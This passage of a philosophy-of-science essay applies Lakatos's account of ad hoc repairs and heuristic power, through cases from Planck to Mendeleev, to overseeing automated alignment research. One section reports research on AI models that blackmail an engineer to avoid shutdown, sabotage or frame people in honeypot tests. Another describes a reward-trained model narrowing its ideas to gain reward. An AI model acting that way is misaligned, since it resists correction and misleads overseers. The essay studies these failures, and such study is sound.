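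The third fault is harder to recognise, since a repair can have it and still make correct predictions. Max Planck had long been trying to prove Wien's law, which describes the radiation from hot bodies, when new measurements contradicted it. In 1900 he constructed a formula that fitted the data. The formula was right, but Lakatos classed it as ad hoc₃ because it belonged to no research programme. Planck was dissatisfied with it too. He later recalled that he began looking for its physical meaning the day he wrote it down, and that search led to quantum theory.

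Scott denies that Planck's step was ad hoc. She defines a step as ad hoc when scientists respond to contrary evidence by accepting a hypothesis that does not follow from the theory's core, its auxiliaries and the evidence taken together. Planck's step passes because his law had to agree with Wien's at the wavelengths where Wien's was accurate, and only one value of his new constant allowed that. This standard is hard to meet, because evidence seldom narrows a researcher's options to one.

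Lakatos thought that much of the psychology Meehl criticised consisted of ad hoc₃ repairs, in which researchers made one empirical adjustment after another with no unifying idea. Hill-climbing can produce the same pattern. Each change to a training method may bring a real gain, even on held-out data, without being connected to the change before it.

### Does the repair fit with anything else?

Later accounts develop the idea behind the third grade. Jarrett Leplin argued in 1975 that scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc when they think the failed test is one of several connected problems, and that any satisfactory solution must deal with more than that one. On his account, scientists who call a hypothesis ad hoc are partly judging the theory itself, which they suspect is not fundamental enough.

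In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc when it fails to cohere with the theory it is meant to save or with accepted background theories. Roughly, neither the theory nor the background gives a reason to believe it. He rejects the common views that ad hoc hypotheses are those without independent empirical support and that the label is merely subjective. An assessor can apply his criterion before new data arrive, which is an advantage over waiting for confirmation. But a repair may conflict with the background theories because those theories are wrong.

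*Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (2022) calls a solution ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it does not diagnose the problem. Syrjänen notes that none of these definitions is generally accepted, and some philosophers suspect that judgments of ad hocness merely reflect scientists' aesthetic taste. Overseers cannot yet leave the judgment to software either. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis proposes a measure of ad hocness, partly so that machines could do more scientific work, but acknowledges that it is impractical in its current form.

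### The contraction hypothesis

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether. If so, the Earth's motion should produce an "ether wind". In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and brought them back together. For arms of length L, a wind of speed v and light of speed c, the round trips should take:

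along the wind: 2L / [c(1 − v²/c²)]

across the wind: 2L / [c√(1 − v²/c²)]

The first travel time is longer, so turning the instrument should have shifted the pattern the two beams made when they met. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size.

George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). This shortens light's round-trip time along the direction of motion by the same factor, making it equal to the round-trip time across that direction, so the expected shift in the interference fringes disappears. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, the shrinkage is only five parts in a billion, and a ruler moving with the body cannot detect it because the ruler shrinks too.

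Popper used the hypothesis in 1934 as an example of a repair with no testable consequences. Lorentz had also thought it untestable for the time being, since nobody understood the forces that hold bodies together. In 1959 Adolf Grünbaum showed that Popper was mistaken. The two times cancel only if the arms are equal. With arms of lengths L₁ and L₂, the contraction leaves a difference of

2(L₁ − L₂) / [c√(1 − v²/c²)]

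which changes whenever v changes. The Earth's speed through the ether should vary as the planet rotates and orbits the Sun, so an instrument with unequal arms should show a shift over days and months. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already looked for one and in 1932 had reported none. The contraction hypothesis by itself was therefore testable, and the test went against it.

Popper admitted the error but replied that FitzGerald's hypothesis was still more ad hoc than Einstein's theory, because ad hocness comes in degrees and falls as testability rises. Lakatos thought this reply failed to distinguish hypotheses that cannot be tested from those that lack independent support, which are ad hoc₂. Physicists around 1900 had called FitzGerald's hypothesis ad hoc in the second sense, because it had no independent evidence in its favour, and several experiments had already refuted a testable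 version of it. Popper's readers later took "ad hoc" to mean that the hypothesis could not be tested, which was false.

The verdict is less clear under the coherence accounts. Lorentz had a reason to expect bodies to shrink, because they would contract if motion changed the forces between molecules in the same way as it changed electrical forces. This was speculative, but it came from within his programme. Einstein's special theory of relativity later kept the factor √(1 − v²/c²) and explained it without an ether, and physics textbooks still include the formula that Popper used as an example of a bad repair.

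### Pauli's neutrino

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If the nucleus always gives up the same amount of energy and the electron takes all of it, every electron should emerge with the same energy. But James Chadwick found in 1914 that the electrons' energies were spread over a continuous range. After several attempts to explain the spread failed, Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy in individual nuclear processes.

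In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested in a joking letter to a conference in Tübingen that an unseen particle carries off the missing energy. He called the proposal a "desperate remedy" and was unsure enough to keep a 1931 lecture on it out of print. In 1936 Paul Dirac was still making fun of the idea, describing a particle that nobody could observe and that some physicists had postulated to make the energy balance.

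The neutrino nevertheless did more than balance the energy. Lakatos points out that it also resolved a separate puzzle about the nitrogen nucleus and implied a sharp upper limit to the electrons' energies. In 1930 physicists did not yet know whether such a limit existed, and experiments published in 1934 supported it. Enrico Fermi built a fuller theory around the particle, but its first version conflicted with the best available data, which came from an isotope then called radium E. Lakatos saw no serious sign that Fermi's programme had progressed by 1936, and he thought Bohr's public support for it that year was premature.

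Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and their colleagues detected the particle in 1956, beside a nuclear reactor. When one of the reactor's neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) strikes a proton, it produces a positron and a neutron, and the team's detector picked up signals from both in quick succession.

The neutrino was never ad hoc₁ by Lakatos's grades. Under the looser description it was ad hoc₂ until 1934, although the particle was just as real in 1930 as in 1956. Vulcan met Popper's rule but did not exist. "Ad hoc" describes people's reasons for a repair at a particular date, so an overseer should date the verdict and revisit it when new test results come in. The label justifies withholding credit from a repair, but not concluding that the repair is false.

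### A worked example: failure in long conversations

Suppose a team trains a model to obey a written honesty policy placed at the start of each conversation. The team claims the trained model will follow the policy in any conversation. It does so in 90% of conversations with ten turns, but in only 50% of those with sixty. An AI agent then suggests two repairs.

The first repair limits the claim to conversations of up to twenty turns. It fits all the results, but it rules out less than the original claim did and predicts nothing new, so it is ad hoc₁. Lakatos described this move in mathematics and called it exception-barring. The restriction might be a sensible warning to customers, but it doesn't explain the failure, so it gives no way to tell whether twenty turns is the right limit for another model.

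The second repair proposes a cause: the model stops following the policy when too much text separates it from the latest question. This has consequences for conversations that nobody has tried. It also has a rival, that the model gives way when a user keeps pressing it. The team can choose conversations on which the two explanations disagree:

| Test conversation | If distance is the cause | If pressure is the cause |
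|---|---|---|
| Two turns, no pressure, a very long document after the policy | Fails | Works |
| Sixty long turns, no pressure | Fails | Works |
| Sixty very short turns, constant pressure | Works | Fails |
| Sixty long turns, constant pressure, policy repeated at the end | Works | Fails |

If the results match the middle column, the second repair has predicted when the failure appears and when it goes away, so it is neither ad hoc₁ nor ad hoc₂. The first row would also count against the twenty-turn limit, which implies that a two-turn conversation is safe.

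Suppose the agent skips the diagnosis and searches through training settings. It discovers that showing every eleventh example twice removes the failure, and the trick then works on a second model. That is a new and successful prediction, but nothing in the idea of teaching a model a written policy suggests it, so the repair is ad hoc₃. The team could reasonably use it, but would have little idea when it might stop working.

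### "Teaching Claude Why"

An experiment at Anthropic compared repairs that differ in much the same way. The company had found that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for one model, Claude Opus 4. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for what caused this behavior and for training that would stop it, and they give the full account of the research in *Teaching Claude Why*.

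The researchers considered three explanations. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities. The third possibility was a gap in the alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. A model acting on its own with software tools might therefore fall back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible.

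Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three "honeypots", test scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The obvious repair was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands, kept only responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then had the assistant also explain its ethical reasoning in the responses. In another dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, gives careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Tokens, the units in the table, are short pieces of text.

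| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two rows tie on the honeypots but differ on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve results on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

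Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, and they explained why they expected that teaching the constitution more directly would also help. They trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the honeypots. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The explanation based on a gap in training also had some success. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises made the honeypot scores improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

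Lakatos's grades apply to claims, so whether training on cases like the test was an ad hoc repair depends on what someone claims the training does. If the claim is only that the model will now do better on honeypots of this kind, the repair is ad hoc₁. The claim predicts good behaviour on honeypots outside the training data, but Lakatos did not count predictions like that as new. He wrote that someone who has seen one white swan and predicts another has made no progress, because a new fact has to be unlikely given what people already know. If the claim is that the model has become better behaved in general, it has plenty of new content, but the audit tested some of that content and found no support for it, so the repair is ad hoc₂.

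Nobody involved seems to have made the broader claim. Kutasov and colleagues describe this kind of training as likely to fix the symptom but not the underlying problem, although they consider it sensible for narrow faults such as a single known jailbreak. They also point out that training on a test's own kind of scenario makes the test that revealed the problem less able to detect misbehaviour. Ad hoc repairs in astronomy and chemistry did not have this drawback. Giving phlogiston negative weight, for example, left the scales as accurate as before.

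The work on advice and principles looks progressive by comparison, because one result suggested an explanation, which in turn suggested a different kind of training that worked. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and compared them by honeypot score, so the audit is better evidence than the 1% honeypot score. They also say they do not fully understand why the methods work or which features of the stories matter.

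In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so advice about ethics was not enough by itself. The benefit may have come from the principles that the rewriting added, but a rival explanation is that it came from more careful writing in general. A dataset with equally polished answers but no ethical reasoning would help to show which explanation is right.

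## What is heuristic power, and can it be judged in advance?

Calling a repair ad hoc₃ assumes that the programme's own ideas could have led to a better one. Heuristic power is the capacity of those ideas to suggest what to try next and, before failures occur, how to handle them. Lakatos located it in the positive heuristic, the programme's plan for developing its protective belt. An overseer deciding whether to fund another month of work would like to assess that plan before the results arrive.

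Lakatos explained the positive heuristic mainly through Newton's work on the planets and Niels Bohr's work on the atom. His fullest explanation is in his 1970 essay, reprinted in the first volume of his papers, *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*.

### Newton's sequence of models

Newton used his first model to derive the inverse-square law of gravitation from Kepler's elliptical orbits. In Lakatos's account, observation had little influence on Newton's subsequent changes to the model until late in the sequence.

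| Model | What prompted the next one |
|---|---|
| One point-like planet, fixed point-like sun | By Newton's third law, the planet must pull on the sun too |
| Sun and planet both circle their common centre of gravity | There are several planets |
| Several planets, each attracted only by the sun | A point with mass would have infinite density |
| Balls instead of points | Planets spin |
| Spinning, wobbling balls | Planets also attract one another |
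| Planets that disturb one another's orbits | Many observations still did not fit |
| Bulging planets | |

The first change is easy to follow in the mathematics. If a sun of mass M stays fixed, a planet at average distance a completes an orbit in a time T, where

T² = 4π²a³ / (GM)

If the sun moves as well, the planet's own mass m enters the formula:

T² = 4π²a³ / [G(M + m)]

Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the second formula makes its year about 0.05% shorter. According to Lakatos, Newton made this correction because his own laws ruled out a fixed Sun, not because of an anomaly in the data. He expected to replace each of the early models, so he would have learned little if one of their predictions had failed.

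### Bohr's atom

By 1913 physicists had good evidence that an atom consists of electrons orbiting a tiny nucleus. They also had a well-tested theory of electromagnetism, which implied that an orbiting electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. Bohr set the contradiction aside. He assumed that electrons in certain orbits do not radiate, and that an atom emits light only when an electron jumps from one of these orbits to another. He still calculated the orbits with ordinary mechanics. Lakatos thought it reasonable to build on inconsistent foundations like these, as long as researchers treat the inconsistency as a problem they still have to solve.

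For an atom with a single electron, Bohr's model gives the wavelengths λ of the emitted light as

1/λ = RZ²(1/n² − 1/k²)

where Z is the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen, 2 for helium), n and k are whole numbers that label the inner and outer orbits, and R is a constant. Physicists already knew the hydrogen lines for n = 2 and n = 3. Lakatos credits the model with three further series, which experimenters found in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

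One known series did not fit. Edward Pickering had seen it in a star in 1896, and Alfred Fowler later produced it in a tube of hydrogen and helium. The lines looked like hydrogen's, but they matched the formula only if k could take values such as 2.5 and 3.5. Bohr replied that they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. With Z = 2 and n = 4, the formula becomes

4R(1/4² − 1/k²) = R[1/2² − 1/(k/2)²]

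so odd values of k look like half-numbers in the hydrogen formula. He predicted that the lines would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, with no hydrogen, and they did.

Fowler then objected that the wavelengths were slightly wrong. They implied that the constant in front of the bracket was 4.0016 times hydrogen's, not 4 times. Bohr answered that his model had kept the nucleus fixed, whereas a real nucleus and electron circle their common centre of gravity. The correction divides R by 1 + (electron mass / nuclear mass). A hydrogen nucleus weighs about 1,836 electron masses and a helium nucleus about 7,294, so the ratio should be

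4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) ≈ 4.0016

Newton had made the same correction to his model of the planets. Fowler conceded the point and soon joined Bohr's programme. In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld replaced the circular orbits with ellipses and added Einstein's correction for fast-moving electrons, which explained why some hydrogen lines are actually two lines close together.

In the early 1920s the supply of new ideas in Bohr's programme began to run out. Its formula for the light from two-atom molecules used the term m², where m is a whole number, and did not fit the data. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted but did not follow from the theory. In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck explained another set of paired lines by supposing that electrons spin, although the electron's surface would then have to move faster than light. Unexplained results accumulated until wave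 mechanics replaced the programme. Physicists still use both m(m + 1) and electron spin, so Bohr's followers could still find correct answers, but their basic ideas no longer led them to those answers.

### What could an observer have seen at the time?

An observer in 1913 could have seen the order in which Bohr took up problems, because his three-part paper that year went from hydrogen to heavier atoms and then to molecules. Any physicist could see that a fixed nucleus was a simplification and expect small errors from it. When Fowler found such an error, the repair followed from the model, and Bohr calculated it from masses that physicists had already measured. An observer in 1924 would instead have found repairs like m(m + 1), which someone had chosen because it fitted the data.

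Lakatos's history makes these signs look clearer than they were. He wrote that Bohr had planned from the start to include the electron's spin, then admitted in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. He called such accounts "rational reconstructions" and warned readers to take some of his statements with "tons" of salt. Lakatos also thought the mathematics of extended bodies had delayed Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade, but Hans Reichenbach held that Newton put the work aside because it disagreed with observation, and published only after a better measurement of the Earth removed the conflict.

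Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, notes that Lakatos thought a programme's hard core and positive heuristic could be reconstructed only with hindsight. Allan adds that historians need clear rules to stop them from selecting convenient material, but offers none. An overseer of AI agents can avoid part of this problem by asking for a dated plan before the work begins.

Heuristic power also has no agreed measure. Lakatos defined it in one place by the number of new facts a programme produced and its capacity to explain its refutations as it grew. Elsewhere he defined it as the power to anticipate new facts. Neither definition provides a unit for counting facts, and both depend on what the programme later does, which can take a long time to become clear. In Lakatos's example, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, until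 in 1905 it explained the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid.

### Laudan's rule for what to pursue

In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed judging the promise of research traditions by their recent performance. A research tradition is a family of theories that share assumptions about what nature contains and how to investigate it. As Von Eckardt (1990) summarises his rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, it is rational to pursue a tradition if its rate of progress is higher than any rival's, where progress means effectiveness at solving problems.

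Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means only spending time developing it. He thought acceptance should depend on the theory's total record. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems but only 2 in the past year, while a new one has solved 10, including 6 in the past year. On Laudan's view, a scientist can reasonably rely on the old tradition while working on the new one. Galileo's early followers were in roughly this position, because Aristotle's physics still dealt with many more problems than theirs did.

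The distinction is useful to an overseer, who may have good reason to fund more work on an alignment method long before relying on it in a model that people use. The rate is harder to apply. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) points out that Laudan needs to count and weigh solved problems. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran solved problems extremely fast if every gain on a benchmark counts as one, but they may have solved none if sycophancy is a single problem.

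A rate also describes the past. Bohr's programme had an excellent rate until shortly before it stalled, and a new idea has no rate yet. Lakatos's signs are more useful in those cases because an assessor can look for them in a plan.

### Experts' ratings of untested ideas

Funders often ask experts which proposals look promising. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested such judgements on proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal on one of seven topics, including safety. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews.

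On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The human writers estimated that their proposals ranked around the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI ideas were not being compared with the writers' best work.

The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, one group's choice of the best and worst quarters of the ideas matched the other's scores 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was 71.9% by the same measure for finished papers submitted to a major AI conference. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time.

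In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea on a topic the researcher had chosen; 24 of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could change experimental details but not the central method. They each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers assessed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

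| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final averages were also lower, but not statistically significantly so when each idea counted once. The AI ideas had therefore lost their lead, but the study did not establish that they were worse.

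More importantly for an overseer, the first ratings barely predicted the second. The correlation between overall scores for the proposals and overall scores given with results was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers who saw results noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high costs. One AI proposal had included a dataset that does not exist.

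Both studies used AI from 2024, so the AI's ideas are a poor guide to what current models can do. The finding about expert judgement is less likely to be out of date, but it comes from a small sample, and only six of the projects concerned safety. The reviewers also rated single ideas rather than research programmes. The proposal form included a fallback plan, which resembles one of Lakatos's signs, but reviewers did not score it separately.

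### Letting the AI see the results

In a follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns an AI system's written idea into code and runs the experiment. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small model for mathematics and to train a small language model faster. In each round, the AI system saw its earlier ideas with their scores, then combined successful ones or proposed something different.

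Within ten rounds, the best mathematics accuracy reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method. The best training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although human experts had reached 2.1. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet produced the best mathematics result in the third round, mostly by tuning the settings of a single discovery. Si and colleagues did not test whether the best ideas work on other data or larger models.

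They also used the scores as rewards to train another model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas. Its average score rose but its best score did not. On the language-model task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. More complicated ideas failed to run more often, so the model got more reward by avoiding them. An overseer who tracked only the average would have seen steady progress while the model proposed fewer new ideas.

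### What would count as heuristic power in an AI agent?

Several ideas in the 2026 experiment closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the AI had no tool for searching the literature. A language model has been trained on so much published research that it can propose a sensible experiment without any guiding theory. A single good idea is therefore weak evidence of how a system chooses ideas, so *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with the distribution in human papers.

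Borrowing does not by itself count against a programme. Sommerfeld took relativity from Einstein, but Lakatos still credited Bohr's programme because its basic ideas showed where relativity was needed. Electrons in Bohr's model move fast enough for relativity to matter. An AI agent's programme could earn credit in the same way if its central claim explains why a published technique should help with the particular failure being studied.

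Lakatos thought scientists need to focus on anomalies only when they are working by trial and error or when their programme is degenerating. An agent that chooses each step only by the last score is working by trial and error, however much the score improves. The work by Kutasov and colleagues had more of a positive heuristic, because their explanation of why ethical advice helped gave them a reason to try documents about Claude's constitution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) represents research as a graph in which results lead to insights and insights lead to new questions. A log in that form would make such connections easier to check, although an agent could add them afterwards.

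A plan is weak evidence on its own, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any project. An overseer could test whether the central idea contributes anything by starting several copies of the same agent. All would receive the relevant literature, but only half would also receive a statement of the idea. Before seeing any results, each copy would list the next experiments and the failures it expects. Suppose eight failures later occur. If the copies with the idea had listed six of them and the others only two, the idea probably helped. If both groups had listed six, the predictions came from the literature or the model's general ability. The overseer would also have to count predicted failures that never happened, because otherwise an agent could do well by listing everything. Historians cannot run this test for Bohr, because they cannot repeat the decade with the same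 physicists and a different theory.

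## How well do the criteria fit the history of science?

Lakatos thought the history of science could be used to test a theory of scientific method. Such a theory implies that some of scientists' past decisions were reasonable and others were not. If it implies that most of the decisions behind our best science were unreasonable, the theory is probably at fault. The result of this test matters to anyone overseeing automated alignment research, because the field is too young to show how often Lakatos's criteria give the right answer.

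### Lakatos's historical test

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos first considered a simple test, which was to reject any theory of method that conflicts with scientists' shared verdicts on particular achievements. Scientists rarely agree on a general definition of good science, but they largely agree that, for example, Newton's mechanics was a triumph. Lakatos called these verdicts "basic value judgments". Popper's theory fails the test because it implies that astronomers were unreasonable to keep Newton's theory for decades after they knew that Mercury did not fit it. Lakatos admitted that every other theory, including his own, would fail too, because no group of scientists is completely rational.

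Lakatos therefore proposed a more lenient version, modelled on his account of research programmes. A philosopher uses a theory of method to divide the past into "internal" history, which the theory explains as reasonable, and "external" history, which needs some other explanation. For instance, Mendelian genetics disappeared from the Soviet Union because Stalin favoured its opponents, and no theory of method could explain that. One theory of method improves on another if it explains more of the past as reasonable and leads historians to facts they did not expect. Lakatos predicted, for example, that where followers of Popper saw one experiment defeat a theory, historians would find a long war of attrition that started before the experiment and continued after it.

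Ernan McMullin and Thomas Kuhn objected that the test is circular, because the philosopher uses a theory of method to decide what belongs in the history, then cites that history as evidence for the theory. Kuhn called Lakatos's history "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos had invited this criticism by suggesting that authors could tell the rational version in the main text and put what really happened in the footnotes. He later called the suggestion an unsuccessful joke.

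Schindler argues in *Beyond footnotes* that the test can avoid circularity. Philosophers would compare how many facts from the same historical record each theory makes rational, without altering the facts. They would also have to agree on how much each fact matters, and Schindler doesn't expect anyone to find a formula for that. Kuhn doubted that the facts could be neutral, since historians have to interpret their sources to establish them. Schindler replies that observations in science also depend on theory, yet they still overturn theories.

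The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry. If a theory of method scores well by approving of what scientists did, a theory that approved of everything would score best but be useless as a guide. Allan points out that Lakatos's two conditions can conflict. A new theory of method might lead historians to many surprising facts but approve of fewer of scientists' decisions than Lakatos's theory does, and Lakatos did not say which condition should count for more.

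Another possible problem is that Lakatos developed his criteria partly by studying Newton and Bohr, so by his own standard the criteria's fit with those episodes is accommodation. An episode that played no part in developing the criteria would be a better test. Lakatos and Zahar offered one in a paper on Copernicus, reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. The paper used a definition of a new fact that Zahar had revised for reasons unrelated to Copernicus.

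### Copernicus against Ptolemy

In Ptolemy's system the Earth stands still and each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger circle. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543. His full system needed about as many circles as Ptolemy's and matched the observed positions about equally well, so neither simplicity nor accuracy clearly favoured it. Kepler and Galileo both supported Copernicus before 1600, and many historians and philosophers have concluded that they were right by luck.

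Copernicus's theory made a striking new prediction about the phases of Venus, but nobody could check it until Galileo used a telescope in 1610. By then Kepler had replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses. Under Lakatos's original criterion, the Copernican programme would therefore have become empirically progressive only when leading astronomers were already abandoning much of it. Lakatos and Zahar called a conclusion like this "rather unwelcome".

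Zahar's definition, on which a known fact is new if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, seemed to give a better result. Planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards against the stars. If the Earth is a planet too, this has to happen whenever it overtakes a slower planet or a faster one overtakes it. For a planet farther from the Sun than the Earth is, let E be the length of the Earth's year, T the time the planet takes to go around the Sun, and S the time between its backward movements. Then

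1/S = 1/E − 1/T

Mars moves backwards about every 780 days, so by the formula it must take about 687 days to circle the Sun. The formula also implies that every outer planet goes more than a year between backward motions, as astronomers had already observed. Ptolemy could reproduce such facts only by adjusting the circles. For example, Venus never appears far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy had to assume that the centre of its epicycle stays in line with the Earth and the Sun, whereas for Copernicus this follows from Venus having a smaller orbit than the Earth.

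Neil Thomason rejected this argument in 1992. Lakatos and Zahar had illustrated it with an imaginary history in which cloudy Polish skies kept astronomers from noticing the planets' backward movements. In fact, Copernicus knew about these movements, and explaining them had long been a central problem of astronomy, so they were not new in Zahar's sense. Thomason accepted that some lesser facts were new in this sense, such as Mars moving backwards over a longer arc than Jupiter. He also complained that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho Brahe, whose system had the planets circling the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth.

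*The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023) defends the original conclusion with a criterion that is close to Worrall's and ignores what Copernicus knew or wanted. On this criterion, an observed fact strongly supports a theory's core if it follows from the core together with other, independent observations, but not from the core alone. Crupi lists nine facts that support Copernicus in this way, including the planets' backward movements. None of them supports Ptolemy's core this way, although astronomers could fit them all into a complete Ptolemaic system.

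Crupi treats Tycho's system as a version of Ptolemy's. But if the core of Tycho's programme includes the claim that the planets circle the Sun, then the planets move relative to the Earth just as they do in Copernicus's system, so the same facts should follow from both. The criterion would then favour both over Ptolemy's but not distinguish between them. An overseer who has to decide what belongs to the core of an AI agent's programme could face the same difficulty.

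Astronomers seem to have argued about this at the time. Christopher Clavius, a Jesuit astronomer, wrote in 1581 that Copernicus's success was not surprising, because true conclusions can follow from false premises. Kepler seems to reply in his *Mysterium* of 1596, where he wrote that someone who puts the Sun at the centre can infer one observed phenomenon from another, which is roughly what Crupi's criterion requires. However, the book's main argument was that the five regular solids determine the spacing of the planets, which is false.

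The case gives Lakatos's criteria only modest support. His first definition of a new fact gave the wrong answer, and Thomason showed that Zahar's definition did not clearly give the right one. Crupi set out to revive Lakatos and Zahar's conclusion, so his criterion's success here is also partly accommodation.

### Did scientists give extra credit for predictions?

Three later theories famously predicted facts that scientists did not know or had forgotten. Historians and philosophers have studied scientists' writings from the time to see whether scientists gave those predictions special credit.

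In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, at the Academy of Sciences in Paris. His theory treated light as a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, a member of the prize committee who thought light consisted of particles, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which seemed strange. The centre is the same distance from every point on the disc's edge, so waves passing the edge would arrive there in step. François Arago, another member, did the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize in 1819.

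Giere presented the episode in 1983 as a clear example of a theory winning acceptance by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Worrall disputed this in 1989, using the committee's report. The report mentions the spot only briefly and gives more space to how well Fresnel's theory fitted measurements he already had of the fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge. The committee members who supported the particle theory also did not convert to the wave theory. They could reward Fresnel for his mathematics without accepting that light was a wave. The report is better evidence of what influenced the committee than the later legend is, although the committee may have been wrong to make so little of the spot.

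Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, and by 1871 he had predicted the properties of three missing elements in detail. Chemists found gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. Gallium's discoverer first measured its density as 4.7 times that of water. Mendeleev, who had predicted about 5.9, suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9.

Maher, whose coin-tossing example appeared earlier, used this case in 1988 to argue that scientists value prediction more than accommodation. Mendeleev's table had accommodated about sixty known elements without convincing most chemists, but their confidence grew once chemists began to discover the elements he had predicted. In 1882 the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal. Eric Scerri and Worrall replied in 2001 that he had shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had produced a similar table but was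 not known for predicting elements. The citation praised the discovery of periodic relations among the atomic weights and did not mention the predictions. Scerri and Worrall thought the table's fit with the known elements mattered at least as much as its predictions.

Mendeleev also predicted elements that do not exist, including two lighter than hydrogen, and accounts of his success often leave these out. Douglas and Magnus conclude that it is still unclear how much his predictions persuaded chemists. Impressive predictions and a good fit with known facts often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

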